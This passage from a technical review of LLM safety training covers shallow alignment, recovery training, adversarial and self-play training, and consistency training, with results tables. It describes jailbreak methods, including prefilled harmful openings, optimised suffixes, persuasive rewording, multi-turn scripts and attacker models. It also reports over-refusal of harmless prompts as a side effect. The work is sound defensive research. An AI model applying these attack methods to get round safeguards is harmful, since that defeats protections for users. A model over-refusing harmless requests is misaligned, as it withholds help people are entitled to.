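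Suppose a model opens compliantly 10% of the time, and an answer's harm score is 1 if it opens compliantly and 0 otherwise. If the only parameter is the log-odds of a compliant opening, the score function is 0.9 for a compliant opening and −0.1 for a refusal, with a mean of zero. The covariance between the score function and the harm score is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) × 0 = 0.09, so training has a gradient that can make compliant openings rarer. After a compliant opening, the expected harm score is 1 whichever token comes next. Because a constant has zero covariance with everything, the gradient is zero at all later positions.

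Young defines the harm horizon as the last position in an answer that still affects the harm score. Past it, the KL term keeps the model close to its starting point, and no other part of the objective opposes it. If this is right, training longer or on more data with the same objective will not make alignment deeper.

### How well the assumptions hold

The proof that the gradient is exactly zero assumes that an early part of the answer completely determines the harm score, which isn't true of real answers. In the test by Qi and colleagues, 43% of the Llama chat model's answers that began with 40 tokens of harmful text still did not count as harmful, so later tokens must have affected the outcome. Young also proves that when the early part only partly determines the score, the gradient at a position shrinks at least in proportion to the typical size of Δ_t there.

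That typical size is an average over answers the model itself writes. If only one answer in a thousand opens compliantly, the later tokens of that answer contribute little to training, even when they greatly affect its harm score. The rarity of compliant openings, the original explanation for RLHF, may therefore matter more than whether the harm is already decided before those later tokens.

Young's formula for how far each position moves also assumes that every position has its own parameters. Language models use the same parameters at every position, so training the opening changes later predictions too. Young allows for this in an appendix and concludes that the later changes are unrelated to harm. But the proof again assumes that harm is already fixed, so nothing could be related to it. Young predicts that a safety-trained model deep in a harmful answer will recover about as rarely as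 its base model.

The paper reports no experiments, but one by Bach and colleagues is relevant to this prediction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the first four tokens of harmful answers. As the model wrote the rest, they lowered the probability of tokens that its base version favoured, in proportion to the difference between the two models. The share of harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Exaggerating the difference would hardly have helped if it were unrelated to harm, which suggests that safety training does affect later positions, though weakly. However, the intervention also affected the tokens right after the fourth, where it may not yet have been settled whether the answer would be harmful.

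The formula also holds only for small values of λ, when training changes the model slightly, and teaching a model to refuse is a larger change. This limitation matters less for the argument because the base model's predictions survive after position k for any λ. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to P_base(y) × e^(−λ × Harm(y)). If the first k tokens fix the harm score, the exponential factor is the same for every continuation of those tokens and cancels out, so the model's predictions after position k match the base model's.

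### A rival explanation: later tokens are already predictable

Young's argument does not cover SFT, whose loss has no harm score and counts every token of the refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give an explanation for SFT and DPO based on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it well, so it has little left to learn from the later tokens.

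Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the logit of the correct token (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This strength is 99 times as great for a token with a probability of 1% as for one with a probability of 99%.

Lyu and colleagues assume that, after some position, the base model gives every token of the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that, at the start of training, the gradient from these later positions is then at most proportional to √(2ε). Over a limited number of small training steps, the model's predictions at these positions stay close to the base model's.

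Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They see this as support for a softer version of the assumption. At a probability of 0.5, however, SFT still raises the token's logit at half its maximum strength, and √(2ε) equals 1, so it doesn't usefully limit the gradient. Predictability probably weakens learning at later positions, but at these probabilities it doesn't stop it.

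The two explanations are compatible, since one depends on which tokens affect harm and the other on which tokens the model can already predict. Under either explanation, the remedy is to train the model to refuse in the middle of a harmful answer.

### Training on answers that turn back

Qi and colleagues built recovery examples from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training minimises

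−log π_θ(r | x, h_≤k)

The resulting text breaks off mid-sentence and turns into a refusal. People would be unlikely to write such an example, and a safety-trained model would rarely produce one. In half of the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest k was chosen at random from 1 to 100.

The researchers trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 such triplets. They gave 80% of the loss weight to a benign anchor, a set of ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

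| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 harmful tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised text, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

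The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary tasks, lowering its win rate on an instruction-following test from 51.8% to 49.5%. Attacks that supplied the opening of an answer, which closely resemble the training examples, now succeeded less than 5% of the time, while attacks using optimised text still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the model's refusals.

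Later models appear to be harder to protect in this way. Bach and colleagues trained four models with a method that suppresses tokens that the base model favours in harmful answers. When they started the answers with long harmful openings, the attack success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for the Llama 2 chat model, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. They compared their method with training on recovery examples only for Llama 2, where that training did almost as well, with a success rate of 0.8%.

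Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on harmful openings can also recover when the harmful text comes later, after part of a refusal. They trained one copy of the Llama 2 chat model on plain refusals, a second on recovering from 50-token harmful openings, and a third on recovering from harmful text inside a refusal. For each of the third copy's examples, they tried 32 random positions and trained on the one from which the model was most likely to continue the harmful answer rather than restart the refusal. The ranges below cover tests with 25 to 100 harmful tokens.

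| Training | Attack success, harmful text at the start (%) | Attack success, harmful text after part of a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3–84.3 | 76.6–85.8 |
| Recovery from openings | 3.8–20.9 | 18.4–34.3 |
| Recovery from the worst position tried | 6.5–21.2 | 2.7–5.9 |

Lyu and colleagues say that training a model to recover from harmful openings transfers poorly to harmful text at later positions, but it still cut the attack success rate at those positions from 76.6% to 18.4% for 25 harmful tokens. They also trained on openings of a single length, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length. Training on the worst position was clearly better against harmful text inside a refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, however, it was worse against harmful openings, with success rates of 13.8% to 29.2%, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% for training on openings.

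On 200 HarmBench requests, worst-position training also reduced the success rate of attacks using optimised text from 34.5% to 2.5%. The baseline was the unmodified Llama 2 chat model, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of position. These methods all train on harmful text prepared in advance, but a model can also learn to recover by training on the answers it gives under attack.

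### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes adding a term to the training objective. At each position in a harmful partial answer, the term penalises the probability that the model does not produce a recovery token, such as the first token of "Sorry". The penalty at position t has weight μγ^(t−1), where μ sets its overall strength and γ, which is at most 1, can make it weaker further into the answer.

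Past the harm horizon, this objective has an exact solution. If the base model recovers with probability p₀, the best model recovers with probability

p* = σ(log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + μγ^(t−1))

The penalty adds its weight to the log-odds of recovery. A base model with a 1% chance of recovery has odds of 1 to 99, or log-odds of about −4.6. A penalty weight of 5 raises the log-odds to 0.4, or a probability of about 60%. The KL divergence from the base model at that position is then about 2.1, which is a substantial change.

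If the base model has only a one-in-a-million chance of recovery, the same weight raises it to about 0.015%, and an even chance would require a weight of 13.8. The effect can also fade quickly at later tokens. With μ = 5 and γ = 0.95, the added log-odds at the 21st token are only 1.8, which raises a 1% chance to about 6%.

Young has not tested the penalty on a model. The solution assumes that training can set the probabilities after each partial answer separately, which may not be possible in a real model because its parameters are shared. A recovery token such as "I" also does not guarantee a recovery, because the answer may still go on to give more instructions.

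### Splitting DPO into refusal and unlearning

DPO could in principle learn from recovery examples too, but Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO's loss is badly suited to teaching refusals. DPO weights its updates by σ(−β × margin), where the margin is how far training has moved the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one. The weight starts at 0.5 and, with the β of 0.5 used in their experiments, falls to about 0.007 at a margin of 10. DPO then almost stops raising the probability of the refusal, even if that probability is still low. They found that DPO made refusal tokens after a harmful opening less probable than in the original model.

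Their alternative, DOOR, replaces DPO's single comparison with two terms:

L_DOOR = −log π_θ(y_s | x, y_h,<k) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log(π_θ(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x)))

Here y_s is a safe answer and y_h a harmful one. The first term is SFT on recovery examples, and its weight does not shrink as the margin grows. The second is an unlearning term that makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model, and it weakens as that answer becomes rarer. The W-DOOR variant gives extra weight to tokens that matter for switching to a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them as tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does.

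Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with a benign anchor in each case. The results for Llama, in per cent, were:

| Training | Supplied openings | Optimised suffixes | Optimised fluent prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| SFT on recovery examples | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
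| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 40.4 |

Recovery examples account for most of the improvement against attacks that supply the opening of the answer. Adding the unlearning term helped more against the two kinds of optimised prompt. Almost none of the methods in this family helped Llama against multi-turn attacks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of long conversations in the training data. W-DOOR did better on Gemma, where it reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 55.4% to 34.7%.

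A model can evidently resist many attacks without being good at recovering from a harmful start. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the circuit-breaker model, which they took ready-made from other researchers, was much weaker than DOOR against supplied openings but much stronger against every other attack. This contradicts their assumption that resistance to supplied openings is a reliable measure of overall robustness.

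### Making the decision before the reply

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the first tokens steer the rest of an answer and use them for an explicit decision. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user really wants, then a label, COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. The model therefore writes the reply with the label already in its context.

They trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on an equal mix of scripted multi-turn attacks and harmless conversations. They rewarded only the last turn, where the attacker makes the harmful request. In one version, a simple rule checked whether the model's label matched the known type of conversation and whether a reply followed. In another, a HarmBench classifier judged the reply, and the model could also choose a third label, SAFE-REDIRECT.

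The table compares these versions with the rival method with the highest average safety on each model. X-Boundary works on representations, and MUSE-D is a form of DPO for conversations. Ma and colleagues trained the rival methods on the same data. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Safe answers, average of five multi-turn tests | Safe answers to human-written attacks | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, XSB |
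|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 52.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| Assessment format, no training | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| Trained with rule | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Trained with judge | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| MUSE-D | 85.7 | 61.5 | 20.4 | 40.9 |
| Assessment format, no training | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
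| Trained with rule | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Trained with judge | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

The method works best against multi-turn attacks, where recovery training did little. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but over-refusal on XSTest at least doubled in all four trained models. Human-written attacks still succeeded between a quarter and two-fifths of the time.

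Several experiments support the idea that the label controls the reply. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line and trained with the assessment alone, safety fell on every test set, and on human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less. When they overwrote the decision with REFUSE on 104 held-out attacks, even the untrained models gave only safe replies. Changing it to COMPLY made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones, so training had changed the replies as well as the labels.

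The protection is still fairly shallow. Ma and colleagues forced a REFUSE and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. Trained Llama models stayed safe for longer and weakened gradually, but training gave Qwen3 only a little extra protection. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker with this much control over the answer outside the method's scope. In their main tests, the attackers followed fixed scripts and could not react to the model's replies, as a real user could.

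## The case for training against a worst-case attacker

Most methods described so far train on harmful examples that researchers prepared in advance. Once a model handles those examples well, they reveal little about its remaining weaknesses. Adversarial training instead repeats the search for attacks as the model changes. Lyu and colleagues' worst-position training did this on a small scale.

The case for adversarial training is that a model that withstands the worst input in some range should withstand every other input in that range. How much this helps depends on how well the search for the worst input works and how many real attacks fall within the range.

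### The inner search and the outer update

Researchers first used adversarial training on image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to the pixels. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the general objective as

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(δ ∈ T(x)) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y the correct output, f_θ the model with parameters θ, L the loss, and E an average over the training data. T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x. The inner search keeps θ fixed and looks for the change δ that makes the loss largest. The outer update adjusts θ to reduce the loss at that δ. After the update, a different change may be the worst, so the search has to run again.

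If the loss is low at the worst change in T(x), it is at least as low at every other change in T(x), including those that nobody has tried. Training on a list of example jailbreaks doesn't guarantee this. However, the guarantee fails if the search misses the worst change, and it doesn't cover attacks outside T(x).

For language models, the objective needs some adjustment. An attacker wants a harmful answer ŷ, so the inner search looks for the δ that makes ŷ most probable. The outer update then minimises the average of

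−log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) − log f_θ(y_u | x_u)

The "toward" term, −log f_θ(y | x + δ), makes a refusal y more likely under attack. The "away" term, log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ), makes the harmful answer ŷ less likely. The last term anchors the model to helpful answers y_u on ordinary prompts x_u. The assurance is weaker than in the original objective because the search targets one particular harmful answer rather than maximizing the whole loss.

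### Making the search affordable

Mazeika and colleagues developed R2D2, which in 2024 became the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to several kinds of attack. It ran an optimisation attack on text during training. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the attack had to try many substitutions. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 2,570 passes through the model for each training example, even though R2D2 updated its attacks only once every several training steps to save computation. They estimate that one parameter update took about 26 minutes on one GPU.

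R2D2 worked well against the attack used in training, but less well against others. *MixAT* (2025) tested the R2D2 version of Zephyr 7B, an open model with few safeguards of its own, on 40 HarmBench requests. Optimised text never succeeded, but persuasive rewording succeeded 65% of the time. The model also refused harmless requests phrased like the ones in its training data, such as "Tell me a story".

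To make the search cheaper, Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the text attack with a continuous attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. Their method, CAT, adds a vector δ_i to the embedding of each token and limits the length of δ_i to a small fraction of the size of a typical embedding. The search takes ten steps of the form

δ ← δ + α × sign(∇_δ log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ))

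Each step moves every number by a fixed amount α in the direction that makes the harmful answer more probable. An attack takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570. An update took 3.2 seconds, though it used a quarter as many examples as an update in R2D2. The full training used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

Most of the altered embeddings don't correspond to any real text, so it was unclear whether the resulting robustness would carry over to text attacks. In Mistral 7B, CAT reduced the success rate of optimised text from 87.5% to 17.5%, but it reduced the success rate of a rewriting attack only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO, a variant with a loss similar to DPO's and no benign anchor, reduced the rewriting attack's success rate to 7.5%. CAT's weak result against rewriting may therefore come from its loss as well as from the attacks used in training.

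The attacks were necessary. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma, with the CAPO loss but without attacks, its robustness did not improve. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under optimised text, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that it rests on only four data points.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the embeddings to the hidden layers, where models represent more abstract features of a text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) divide the model into a part f that turns text into activations and a part g that turns the activations into an answer. The inner search looks for a disturbance δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ), so that the model gives the harmful answer ŷ. The outer update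 then trains the model to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that it gives the refusal y despite the disturbance. In earlier versions of LAT, the disturbance only pushed the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that aiming it at a specific harmful answer gave similar results against some attacks and much better ones against others.

In the LAT experiments, the attacks disturbed four evenly spaced hidden layers, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. Training combined these with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training. On Llama 2 7B, the combination needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and matched or beat it on all but one measure. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that supply the start of an answer succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the full combination, which also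 lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama 3 experiment had no version with embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show how much the hidden-layer attacks added. *MixAT* describes LAT as difficult to tune, because settings that made models more robust also made them noticeably less helpful.

### Centring continuous attacks on reworded requests

A continuous attack stays close to its starting point. If it starts from a plain harmful request, it may never get near a prompt that makes the same request in a very different way. MixAT therefore starts many of its continuous attacks from rewordings. Its search set is

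{x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ r}

R(x) contains rewordings of the request x, and r limits the size of the continuous change. A language model writes the rewordings using 40 persuasion strategies. By default, half of the training batches start from rewordings and half from plain requests.

The table shows best-of-all attack success for seven kinds of attack on 40 requests, in per cent.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
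|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Continuous attacks on plain requests (CAT) | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| Rewordings only | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| Continuous attacks and rewordings in separate batches | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Continuous attacks centred on rewordings (MixAT) | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| MixAT plus some optimised text | 7.5 | 15.0 |

Using both kinds of attack improved robustness the most. Centring one attack on the other gave a smaller improvement of three requests on Zephyr and five on Llama. The gains also came with over-refusal, as MixAT's version of Llama answered only 40% of XSTest's harmless requests.

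MixAT also tested whether attacks need to be updated as the model trains. In a static version, the researchers generated all the attacks once, against the original model. The best-of-all attack success rate rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama and doubled on Zephyr. This is good evidence that adapting the attacks during training makes models more robust, since both versions used the same kinds of attack and differed only in whether the attacks adapted.

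Training Zephyr cost an estimated $11 with MixAT and $192 with R2D2. Adding optimised text to a tenth of MixAT's training mix raised the estimate to $80, so text attacks are expensive even in small amounts.

### Covering the range of natural prompts

Rewording strategies still come from a list. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this is why adversarially trained models can withstand elaborate optimised attacks yet comply when a user rephrases a request in the past tense or another language. Their method is distributional adversarial training (DAT).

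The robust loss ℓ_rob(x, y; θ) is the model's loss at the worst perturbation near prompt x. The population robust risk averages this loss over all the prompts and answers that occur in natural language, while the empirical robust risk averages it over a training set. A model can therefore fail because training did not find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, or because no training prompt resembles the one a user writes. R2D2, CAT and LAT mainly addressed the first problem, while DAT also addresses the second.

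Covering natural-language attacks requires sampling prompts that people might plausibly write and that lead to harmful answers. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt, but this task requires the reverse. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so it can start from a harmful answer and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. Hu and colleagues found that such prompts also worked on other models more often than optimised text did, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses many models share.

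For each harmful request in HarmBench's training set, the researchers had a diffusion model called LLaDA write 1,000 prompts. They tested these on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful answers, for a total of 1,600. They then ran continuous attacks starting from these prompts. The full loss is

L_DAT = E_(y ∼ D_harm, x ∼ p_diff(x | y)) [ max_δ L_adv(x + δ, y, y_refusal) ] + λ × L_KL

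L_adv = log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(y_refusal | x + δ)

L_KL = E_(x ∼ D_ret) [ KL(p_θ₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)) ]

D_harm is the set of harmful answers, and p_diff(x | y) is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for answer y. L_adv contains the same away and toward terms as before. L_KL, the benign anchor, keeps the trained model p_θ close to the original model p_θ₀ on the ordinary prompts in D_ret, and λ sets its weight. Hu and colleagues left the size of δ practically unlimited and restricted only the number of attack steps, to 20 for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B.

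### The bound and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues prove that the risk under the diffusion model's prompts, R_diff, is close to the population risk, R_pop, if the diffusion model imitates natural prompts well. Suppose the robust loss always lies between −M and M, and suppose that

E_y [ TV(q(· | y), p_diff(· | y)) ] ≤ ε

Here q(· | y) is the true distribution of prompts that lead to the harmful answer y. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Then

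|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

To prove this, the researchers fix an answer y and replace one prompt distribution with the other. This changes the average of any quantity between −M and M by at most 2M times the distance between the distributions. Averaging over the harmful answers gives the bound.

If M is 5 and ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1. If ε is 1, the bound is 10, which holds for any two averages of numbers between −5 and 5. The bound is only useful if ε is small, and Hu and colleagues did not measure ε. They note that clipping the loss would guarantee a finite M, but they removed CAT's cut-offs on its losses in their experiments because robustness improved without them. Keeping only 16 of every 1,000 prompts also changes the distribution, so the model did not train on the distribution in the theorem. The bound gives a reason to expect that better coverage helps, but it doesn't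 guarantee that the trained models are robust.

### Testing the two parts of DAT

The ablations, which removed or varied parts of the method, provide more direct evidence. The researchers tested the models on 100 JailbreakBench requests, using a natural-prompt attack that draws on prompts from a diffusion model. The attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 54% to 22% as the number of training prompts per harmful request increased from 1 to 16.

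The effectiveness of the training prompts also mattered. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 most effective prompts out of each 1,000, the model withstood the natural-prompt attack on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective ones at a similar level of over-refusal. Even a single effective prompt per request gave 46%. The model seems to learn little from prompts that wouldn't have produced a harmful answer anyway.

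The next table compares attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B trained with only one part of DAT and with both.

| Training | Optimised text | Repeated small random changes | Natural prompts | Best of all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous attacks only (CAT) | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Natural prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Both (DAT) | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Each part protected against attacks that the other did not. The natural-prompt attack succeeded against DAT 32% of the time here and 22% of the time in the experiment with different numbers of prompts, so results for the same method can vary by ten percentage points.

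The natural-prompt attack was also the one that most resembled DAT's training data, since a diffusion model wrote the prompts for both. The harmful requests came from different test sets, so the model had not simply memorised them. But the five attacks did not include translation or the past tense, the two examples Hu and colleagues use to motivate the method, so whether DAT fixes those failures is untested.

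### Attackers that learn

Another way to search through natural language is to train a language model as the attacker. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, has the model rewrite a request as the attacker and then answer the rewritten version as the defender. Another model judges the result, and what one role gains the other loses. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker wins on these if it provokes a refusal, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

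Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always refuse, which they assume earns a reward of zero, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version, which assumes that the defender gives its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This is close to assuming robustness. Neither proof shows that training reaches the equilibrium, and in both "safe" means only that the judge gives a non-negative reward.

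The experiments offer better support. On Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful requests fell from 74.2% to 51.4% with reinforcement learning against fixed attacks, and to 27.2% with self-play. Both trained models became worse at conversation. Adding SFT on the model's own earlier answers fixed this, but raised the attack success rate against the self-play model to 37.2%. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks under self-play.

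Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks is itself unsafe. They also object to making the game zero-sum, because the attacker can then win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models and rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer separately.

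Paulus and colleagues then ran new attacks directly against the trained models. On Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame reduced the success rates of two rewriting attacks from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. Attacks using optimised text still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. When the researchers stopped the attacker from learning to jailbreak, the success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Other design choices mattered more, as the rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers separately and to 49.5% when the training text came from the latest versions of the two models instead of a running average of recent versions.

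MAGIC also trains separate models, but in its experiment the learning attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers first taught the attacker 20 rewriting strategies, then alternated between training it and training the defender. On Qwen2.5 7B, the full method reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8%. Freezing the attacker after its initial training reduced attack success further, to 12.7%, but the model then answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the full method. A defender trained on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, also reached 12.7% but answered only 49.6% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

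### When attackers narrow and defenders forget

Learned attackers can settle on a few successful strategies, and defenders can lose their resistance to attacks they no longer encounter. As an example of the first problem, *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of *MAGIC*'s attacker against four models it had not trained with fell from 43.9% to 14.3% between training steps 150 and 300. To counter the second problem, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) stores failed attacks and failed refusals from self-play and trains on them again, while *DACE* addresses both problems.

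DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack. It rewards variety by measuring how much a new attack increases the entropy of the stored collection, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread over the 120 cells. It divides this increase by the largest possible increase at that point, so an attack in the emptiest cell earns the full reward of 1, however large the collection has become.

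For the defender, DACE stores successful attacks and repeats some of them later. It estimates the danger of a stored attack as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

where s and f are the numbers of successes and failures so far. Both numbers shrink by 10% each round, because old results say less about the current defender. A new attack starts at 2/3. If it then fails twice, the estimate falls to 0.4 before any shrinkage, which is below the 0.45 at which DACE can discard it. DACE also adds randomness to its selection, so that attacks with few trials get another chance.

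Late in training, DACE's attacker used 88.3% of the cells, while MAGIC's used 45.8%. Its attacks were only slightly more evenly spread, with an entropy of 3.46 versus 3.38 out of a possible 4.79, so it still favoured some strategies heavily. Its success rate against unfamiliar models kept rising, from 63.5% at step 150 to 67.7% at step 300. The defender also improved. On Qwen2.5 7B, a rewriting attack not used in training succeeded 44.4% of the time against the original model, 25.3% against MAGIC and 17.8% against DACE.

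### Attacks outside the search

Critics can object that all these methods prepare a model only for attacks that someone thought to search for. R2D2's weakness against rewording and CAT's failure against natural prompts support this objection. DACE's grid also has to list its attack styles in advance.

The objection has less force against continuous attacks, because nobody has to specify the wording they represent. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training to switch on harmful behaviour. Adversarial training on text struggles to find an unknown trigger, and an earlier study found that it could strengthen a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues removed backdoors more effectively, without knowing the triggers, by adding continuous attacks on the model's hidden layers to DPO.

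Robustness can also extend to text attacks outside the training set. MixAT trained Llama 3 8B on prepared persuasion strategies and continuous attacks, and this reduced the success rate of a rewriting attack not used in training from 67.5% to 2.5%. That attack also works by rewording, so it is fairly close to the training attacks.

Multi-turn attacks are a harder test for DACE, which trained only on single prompts. Yu and colleagues tried ten multi-turn strategies for each of 158 HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5 7B. At least one strategy succeeded on 94.9% of requests for the original model, 85.4% for the MAGIC version and 79.1% for the DACE version. Individual strategies succeeded 37.5% of the time against DACE, down from 50.7% against the original model. Training on single prompts therefore gave some protection in conversations, but an attacker who could try all ten strategies still succeeded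 on most requests.

Developers can widen the search for attacks once they know what it misses. Adding optimised text to MixAT reduced the success rate of optimised-text attacks on Llama 3 8B from 22.5% to 2.5%. Paulus and colleagues left unreadable attacks out of AdvGame's search, reasoning that a separate filter can detect text that people are unlikely to write.

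## The case for teaching a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one

A safety-trained model already refuses most plainly stated harmful requests. A jailbreak succeeds when disguising the same request changes the model's answer. On this view, training should teach the model to respond to the disguised request as it would to the plain one. The training target is the model's own answer to the plain request, so nobody has to write a refusal for it to imitate. CAT and DAT, by contrast, train the model toward a refusal chosen in advance.

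### Consistency in answers and in activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of this idea. The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), is SFT with a particular choice of target. Before training, the model π_0 writes an answer y to each plain request x. Training then minimises

L_BCT = −log π_θ(y | x̃)

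where x̃ is the same request in disguise.

The activation version, ACT, uses no answers at all. It compares how the model processes the two prompts, using the vector of numbers that passes from each layer to the next. If h(t, l) is this vector at token position t after layer l, ACT minimises the average over positions and layers of

‖h_θ(t, l; x̃) − h_0(t, l; x)‖²

The subscript 0 again marks the model before training. Because the two prompts differ in length, the researchers compared only the tokens that both prompts end with. Training became unstable when they used every position.

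The jailbreak data came from HarmBench requests, which the researchers disguised with role play, added text or long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. For comparison, they trained with DPO, with the answer to the plain request as the preferred response and the answer to the disguised request as the rejected one. They also tried SFT on answers from an older model. The table shows results, in per cent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless prompts.

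| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
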